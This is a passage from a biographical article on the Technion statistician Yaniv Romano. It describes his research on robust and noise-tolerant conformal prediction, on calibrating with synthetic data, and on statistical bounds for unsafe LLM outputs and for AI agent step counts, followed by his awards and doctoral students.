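Romano and Tsui-Wei Weng, two of the four authors, later corrected this with Ge Yan in *Provably Robust Conformal Prediction with Improved Efficiency* (Yan, Romano and Weng, 2024). They concluded that the original guarantee is invalid for the algorithm as people run it in practice. Bounding the error separately for each calibration example does not help much, because with 10,000 examples and 99.9 percent confidence in each bound, the chance that all of them hold is about 1 in 22,000.

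They solved this by using the estimate itself as the score. The ranking argument from ordinary conformal prediction also works for random scores, as long as calibration and new cases receive them in the same way. The calibration examples therefore need no error bounds, and the new image needs two, one for its original version and one for the altered version. For N noisy copies, each bound is √(ln(1/β)/(2N)), where β is the probability that it fails. Yan and colleagues used 256 copies and a β of 0.001, for an error margin of 0.116. They also raised the coverage target from 90 to 90.2 percent to allow for the two possible failures.

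This restores the guarantee but can make the prediction sets uninformative. With these margins and the allowance for the attack, any calibration threshold above about 0.64 lets in every label, even one with the worst possible score of 1. In the experiments, the repaired method on its own produced sets that contained all 10, 100 or 1,000 labels.

Yan and colleagues then reshaped the scores with a steep curve that preserves their order but pushes most of them towards 0 or 1. This leaves fewer scores near the threshold, so raising it admits fewer wrong labels. The average set shrank to 2.3 labels on CIFAR-10. Adding retraining reduced it to 18 on CIFAR-100, and adding a tighter error bound reduced it to 59 on ImageNet, down from 1,000 but still hard to use.

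*Verifiably Robust Conformal Prediction* (2024) accepts the correction and avoids smoothing. It uses software to verify how a network behaves under small changes to its input. The title of *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) suggests that how much to give up for such guarantees is still an open question.

### Wrong labels

Conformal prediction also assumes that the calibration labels are correct. In *Conformal Prediction is Robust to Label Noise*, a keynote talk at a symposium in Cyprus, Romano (2023) cited an analysis of ten widely used datasets in which an average of 3.4 percent of labels were wrong. The figure for ImageNet was 6 percent.

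As the talk's title suggests, users can often ignore the problem. A wrong label usually fits the model's predictions poorly, so it gets a high error score. These high scores tend to raise the threshold, which makes the sets larger than necessary but keeps the true answer inside.

In *Label Noise Robustness of Conformal Prediction*, Einbinder, Feldman and colleagues (2024) tested this on 10,000 small photographs, each labelled by about 50 people. They treated the majority vote as the truth and calibrated on the labels of a single annotator, which were wrong about 5 percent of the time. With a target of 90 percent, the prediction sets contained the true label about 93 percent of the time.

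If the sets contain the recorded label 90 percent of the time and 5 percent of recorded labels are wrong, they must contain the true label at least 85 percent of the time. Einbinder and colleagues gave a general condition under which coverage of the true label cannot fall below 90 percent. For any cutoff, the true label's score must be at least as likely as the recorded label's to fall below it. The calibrated threshold admits the recorded label 90 percent of the time, so under this condition it admits the true label at least as often.

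For numerical answers, three things together are sufficient:

- The errors are symmetric around zero and independent of the true value.
- For any given input, the true values are spread symmetrically around a single peak.
- The prediction interval contains the median.

In classification, the noise must be what Einbinder and colleagues call "dispersive", meaning that it makes the label probabilities more even without changing their order. The prediction set must also contain the most likely labels.

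Other errors do reduce coverage. In one simulation, coverage fell when examples from the rarest classes were given the label of the most common class. Something similar can happen in medicine, when annotators mark a few abnormal scans as normal. A model that makes the same mistake then gets a low error score, so calibration does not detect the problem. Coverage also fell when errors pulled numerical values towards their average, which made the intervals too narrow, or when they pushed all values upwards. More generally, Einbinder and colleagues proved that for any noise that changes the distribution of labels, there is some score function for which noisy labels give lower coverage than clean ones.

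The claim became narrower over time. In *Conformal Prediction is Robust to Label Noise*, Einbinder, Bates and colleagues (2022) argued that the method works "unless the noise distribution is adversarially designed". That was too strong even then, because they included the rare-class simulation in the same paper and described such errors as "not uncommon in medical applications". The summary published with the 2023 symposium narrowed the title to *Conformal Prediction is Robust to Dispersive Label Noise*. Even the narrower claim holds only under the other conditions. In the 2024 paper, symmetric noise led to too many misses on simulated data with two separate peaks, which the team had designed to violate the assumptions.

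Another objection is that valid sets can still be needlessly large. *Adaptive conformal classification with noisy labels* (2023), by Sesia and colleagues, describes the standard method's extra caution as often excessive and estimates how much of it to remove. Einbinder and colleagues acknowledged that this brings coverage closer to the target, but replied that they aimed to find out when the standard method is safe without changes. Removing the excess requires some knowledge of the label errors. For example, *Exploring the Noise Robustness of Online Conformal Prediction* (2025) presents a method that eliminates the coverage gap for data that arrive one case at a time, but only if the errors are spread evenly over the classes and the user knows how common they are.

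## Safety guarantees, tenure and present role, 2024 to 2026

In 2024 Romano won the Henry Taub Prize for Academic Excellence and the Krill Prize. The Wolf Foundation gives up to ten Krill Prizes a year to researchers whom Israeli universities nominate. Technion's *Congratulations to Dr. Yaniv Romano on winning the prestigious Krill Prize* (2024) cites his tools for checking the conclusions of machine-learning algorithms, his theoretical work on deep learning and his image restoration methods.

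In September, Technion's *Congratulations to Dr. Yaniv Romano on receiving a grant* (2024) announced a larger award, a European Research Council grant worth €1.5 million that runs until 2029. In 2025 Romano joined the Israel Young Academy, which chooses members for academic excellence and public involvement, according to Technion's *Warm Congratulations To Dr. Yaniv Romano On Joining The Israeli Young Academy* (2025). He became an associate professor with tenure that August.

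### SafetyBounds

The European grant pays for SafetyBounds, a project whose aim is to put "precise, interpretable, and robust error bounds" on machine-learning predictions, according to CORDIS, the European Union's database of research projects. "Safety" here mostly means that users know how often a prediction will be wrong. The plan is to build protective layers that fit around any black-box model and monitor it. The project addresses three problems:

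- **Scarce data:** there may be too few labelled examples to give a useful guarantee for a particular group of people.
- **Poor-quality data:** labels may be wrong or missing, as in the group's earlier work on label noise.
- **Drift:** the data may change after a model goes into use, and up-to-date labels may not be available.

In *Statistics-Powered Safe ML*, a lecture at the Technion in May 2025, Romano (2025) connected these problems to two limits of standard conformal prediction. First, its coverage guarantee is only marginal, and a separate guarantee for a small group needs data that may be scarce. Second, it assumes independent draws from one source, an assumption that poor labels and drift both violate.

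### Calibrating with synthetic data

A small group may not have the 19 calibration examples needed for a useful prediction set with 95 percent coverage. Image generators can supply thousands more, but these may differ from real images in unknown ways, and the coverage guarantee no longer holds if they are treated as real. *Synthetic-Powered Predictive Inference* (Bashari, Lotan and colleagues, 2025) proposed a way to use synthetic data without assuming that they match real data.

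The method gives every real and synthetic example an error score. For each rank among the real scores, it then calculates a window of synthetic scores where the real score of that rank would probably fall if both kinds had the same distribution. To test a candidate label for a new image, the method finds the rank of the label's score among the real scores and replaces the score with the closest suitable synthetic score in that rank's window. The label enters the prediction set if the replacement is among the lowest 95 percent of synthetic scores. The windows limit the damage from bad synthetic data because a score's rank among the real scores restricts which synthetic scores can replace it.

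In the main test, Bashari and her coauthors used 15 real images and 1,000 synthetic ones. With their settings, the threshold is the larger of the highest real score and the 952nd lowest synthetic score. By the usual ranking argument, a new real image has a 1 in 16 chance of scoring higher than all 15 real calibration images. Coverage is therefore at least 15/16, or 93.75 percent, however poor the synthetic data are. If the synthetic scores are much too high, the sets become large and coverage approaches 100 percent. If they match the real ones perfectly, coverage is between 96 and 97 percent.

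The minimum is thus slightly below the 95 percent target. It depends on the target, the two sample sizes and the width of the windows, and users can adjust the method to set their own minimum. The minimum holds even if users select synthetic examples that resemble the real ones, as long as they decide in advance how many to select. The real examples and the new case must still be exchangeable.

The test used photographs from 30 ImageNet classes and synthetic images from Stable Diffusion, an image generator. The error score came from Romano's 2020 paper with Sesia and Candès. Over 100 repetitions, calibration on the 15 real images alone gave sets containing all 30 labels. Calibration on synthetic images alone gave too little coverage for some classes. The combined method stayed within its theoretical limits and produced smaller sets. When Bashari and colleagues calibrated each class separately,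 with 15 real and 1,000 synthetic images per class, they saw the same pattern. In another test, they replaced the synthetic data with an older panel of a US medical survey and used CQR's error score. Coverage was close to the 90 percent target.

Using the highest score among the 15 real images as the threshold would give 93.75 percent coverage without any synthetic data. But this threshold is unstable, and 15 unusually easy images would make it far too low. Good synthetic data keep the threshold from falling too far.

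In a follow-up paper, *General Synthetic-Powered Inference*, Bashari, Lee and colleagues (2025) calibrated on real images alone with a coverage target of 93 percent, and coverage for the magpie class was as low as 60 percent in some runs. Adding synthetic images kept it close to 95 percent, with much less variation. But calibrating only on synthetic images of Siberian huskies gave just 60 percent coverage, even though the images looked convincing.

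In the lecture, Romano compared the work with a 1941 result by the statistician Samuel Wilks, who found that a stable prediction interval requires about 1,000 samples. Romano said synthetic data can break this limit, which is true if the synthetic scores resemble the real ones. If they are much too low, the threshold is again the highest real score, and coverage is as unstable as before.

The follow-up method also works with other statistical procedures, including hypothesis tests. It runs the procedure three times: on the real data at the chosen error rate α, on the real data at a slightly higher rate α + ε, and on the real and synthetic data together at α. For prediction sets, it combines the results as follows:

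C = C(real, α) ∩ [C(all data, α) ∪ C(real, α + ε)].

The result is never larger than the ordinary set. It normally contains the whole set for α + ε, so the error rate cannot exceed α + ε however bad the synthetic data are. The user accepts this extra risk of ε in exchange for a possible gain.

Bashari and colleagues tried this on AlphaFold2, which predicts the three-dimensional structure of proteins from their sequence. They wanted to withhold the unreliable parts of each prediction so that, on average, at most 5 percent of a protein's amino acids were both accepted and misplaced by more than 3 ångströms. They had real structures for only ten proteins, too few to support a 5 percent limit, so the standard method withheld everything. They then added 1,000 related sequences with estimated errors and set ε to 5 percent.

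For one difficult protein, the new method accepted 14.4 percent of the structure, and about half of that part was wrong by more than 3 ångströms. These errors made up about 7 percent of the whole protein. This does not violate the guarantee, which limits errors as a share of the whole protein and only on average over proteins. But a biologist who wants to rely on the accepted part would need a different guarantee.

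### How long until an unsafe response?

A language model can answer the same prompt differently each time, so a prompt that produces 500 harmless responses may still produce a toxic one later. In *Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs*, Davidov, Feldman and colleagues (2025) proposed predicting how many responses it takes to get the first unsafe one. Romano and Ron Kimmel jointly advised Hen Davidov as a master's student.

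They treat this number, T, as a survival time. When a medical trial ends, researchers know only that the surviving patients will live longer than the trial lasted. Similarly, 500 safe responses show only that T is greater than 500. Statisticians call such data censored and have methods for handling them.

If responses are independent and each has the same chance of being unsafe, that chance determines the distribution of T. If the chance is 1 in 1,000, for example, there is a 90 percent probability that the first 105 responses will all be safe. T is also meaningful when each response depends on earlier ones, as when an attacker keeps revising a prompt to get around a model's safeguards.

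The method gives each prompt X a lower bound L(X), with the aim that

P(T ≥ L(X)) ≥ 1 − α.

At α = 0.1 and a bound of 106, one would expect the first 105 responses to be safe. The bound should be wrong for at most about one prompt in ten. The procedure has four steps:

1. Generate many responses to each training prompt, and train a model to estimate the quantiles of T from the prompt.
2. For each calibration prompt, choose a maximum number of responses and a probability π of testing the prompt at all. Then decide at random whether to test it.
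3. For each candidate quantile level, find the tested prompts that produced an unsafe response earlier than the model's estimate, and count each one 1/π times. Divide the total by the number of calibration prompts to estimate the failure rate.
4. Use the highest quantile level for which the estimated failure rate, there and at all lower levels, is at most α.

The weights in step 3 make up for the prompts that nobody tested. If π is 0.25, each failure counts four times. Large weights make the estimate erratic, so Davidov and colleagues chose the probabilities that give the smallest average weight within a fixed budget. Each probability is proportional to one over the square root of the prompt's maximum number of responses, unless it reaches the limit of 1. Below that limit, a prompt with a maximum of 400 responses is half as likely to be tested as one with a maximum of 100.

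The proven guarantee is weaker than the target. With probability at least 1 − δ over the calibration data,

coverage ≥ 1 − α − √((2γ² + 5) ln(1/δ) / n),

where n is the number of calibration prompts and γ is the largest possible weight. For 20,000 prompts, a largest weight of 10 and δ = 0.1, the last term is about 15 percentage points. A target of 90 percent then guarantees only about 75 percent.

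Coverage was much closer to the target in the experiment. Davidov and her coauthors gave Llama 3.2 1B, a small language model, the first half of each of the 99,442 sentences in RealToxicityPrompts to complete. A toxicity classifier judged which of the about 30 million responses were unsafe. Their method stayed close to 90 percent coverage at every budget they tried, and its bounds became higher, and so more informative, as the budget grew. Without calibration, the bounds were too cautious, and a simpler way of spending the budget led to too many failures when the budget was small.

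This budget does not include training, which used half of the sentences as prompts with 500 responses each, nearly 25 million in total. Once the system is ready, it can give a bound for a new prompt without generating any responses.

Coverage is again only marginal, so the 90 percent rate may not hold if someone selects only the prompts with the highest bounds because they look safest. The guarantee also requires new prompts to come from the same source as the calibration prompts, and "unsafe" means whatever the classifier flags. Davidov and colleagues acknowledged all three limits. The experiment covered toxic language in one small model, so it provides little evidence about rarer or more serious harms in larger ones.

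### How many steps will an agent need?

In 2026 Feldman and Romano applied a similar approach to multi-turn jailbreaks, which are attempts to get around a model's safeguards over several turns of a conversation. In November *How Efficient Is Your Agent?* (Lotan, Feldman and Romano, 2026) addressed AI agents, which use a language model to carry out tasks in many steps. Before each task, the method gives an upper bound on the number of steps until success. The bound is meant to hold for 90 percent of tasks on average over a long sequence, even if the tasks change over time.

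The method builds on adaptive conformal inference, which Isaac Gibbs and Candès introduced in 2021. It raises later bounds when a task takes longer than its bound and lowers them when the bound holds. With a 90 percent target, the adjustment after a failure is nine times as large as the adjustment after a success, so the two balance when one bound in ten fails.

But running every task up to its bound uses a lot of resources. The new method therefore runs each task up to its bound with probability π and otherwise skips it, which leaves unknown whether the bound would have held for the skipped tasks. Counting each observed failure 1/π times and everything else as zero gives the right failure rate on average, but it made the bounds too high in the experiments.

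Lotan and colleagues add a model's estimate, ρ, of the chance that the bound will fail. A skipped task contributes ρ. A task that runs contributes ρ(1 − 1/π), plus 1/π if the bound fails. Suppose π is 0.25 and the true chance of failure is 0.1, but the model estimates 0.3. A skipped task then contributes 0.3, an observed failure 3.1 and an observed success −0.9. Weighted by how often each happens, these average exactly 0.1, the true chance of failure. A poor estimate can make individual contributions vary more, but it does not change their average.

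They tested the method on software engineering, searches of medical literature and tasks with detailed instructions. Uncalibrated bounds failed too often in the first two settings. The simpler weighting method was too cautious there, while the new method came closer to 90 percent with lower bounds.

The proven guarantee is again weaker than these results. It includes a deduction for chance, which depends on the smallest probability of running a task. If that probability is 10 percent, the deduction after 1,000 tasks is about 21 percentage points at 90 percent confidence, and other terms can raise or lower the total. The guarantee also requires a reliable test for success. Lotan and colleagues suggest using such bounds for unsafe events too, but warn against treating them as "a complete certificate of system reliability or safety".

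### Public statements on AI

In February and June 2024, Romano gave a talk to business audiences titled "Even computers don't always tell the truth: a polygraph for AI". The comparison is loose, because a polygraph is supposed to assess a single statement, while conformal prediction controls the error rate over many predictions and cannot identify which ones are wrong.

When Romano joined the Young Academy, the Technion quoted him as saying that AI research is largely "experimental science", done by trial and error. He said his group therefore develops technology that "wraps" AI systems and ensures that their conclusions are reliable under minimal assumptions.

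Technion's *Prof. Yaniv Romano, Member of the Young Israeli Academy* (2026) quotes from an interview with Romano on the Israeli news site Ynet. In the quoted passage, he credits Elad with showing him the beauty of mathematics and says that he and his students dream of making the world better and more trustworthy. He hopes for a world "where artificial intelligence will reveal the truth to us". These remarks and his 2025 lecture slides are about reliable predictions and do not address catastrophic risk, AI alignment or regulation.

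### Present role and students

Romano remains an associate professor in both of his Technion departments. In October 2025, Romano listed seven doctoral students:

| Student | Expected finish | Thesis topic |
|---|---|---|
| Shalev Shaer | 2025 | Testing which features matter |
| Bat-Sheva Einbinder | 2026 | Uncertainty-aware learning and calibration |
| Shai Feldman | 2026 | Uncertainty of individual predictions in regression |
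| Meshi Bashari | 2027 | Learning from partly labelled data |
| Roy Maor Lotan | 2027 | Models that can decline to answer |
| Liran Ringel | 2028 | Uncertainty in time series |
| Elad Tolochinsky | 2029 | Statistical methods for language models |

Some may have finished since then, but Feldman and Maor Lotan still listed the Technion as their affiliation in November 2026. Yaniv Tenzer joined the group as a research associate in March 2025. Of the former master's students, Gendler went to Amazon and Nitai Fingerhut to Apple. Davidov won a Rhodes Scholarship and later joined Oxford's statistics department.
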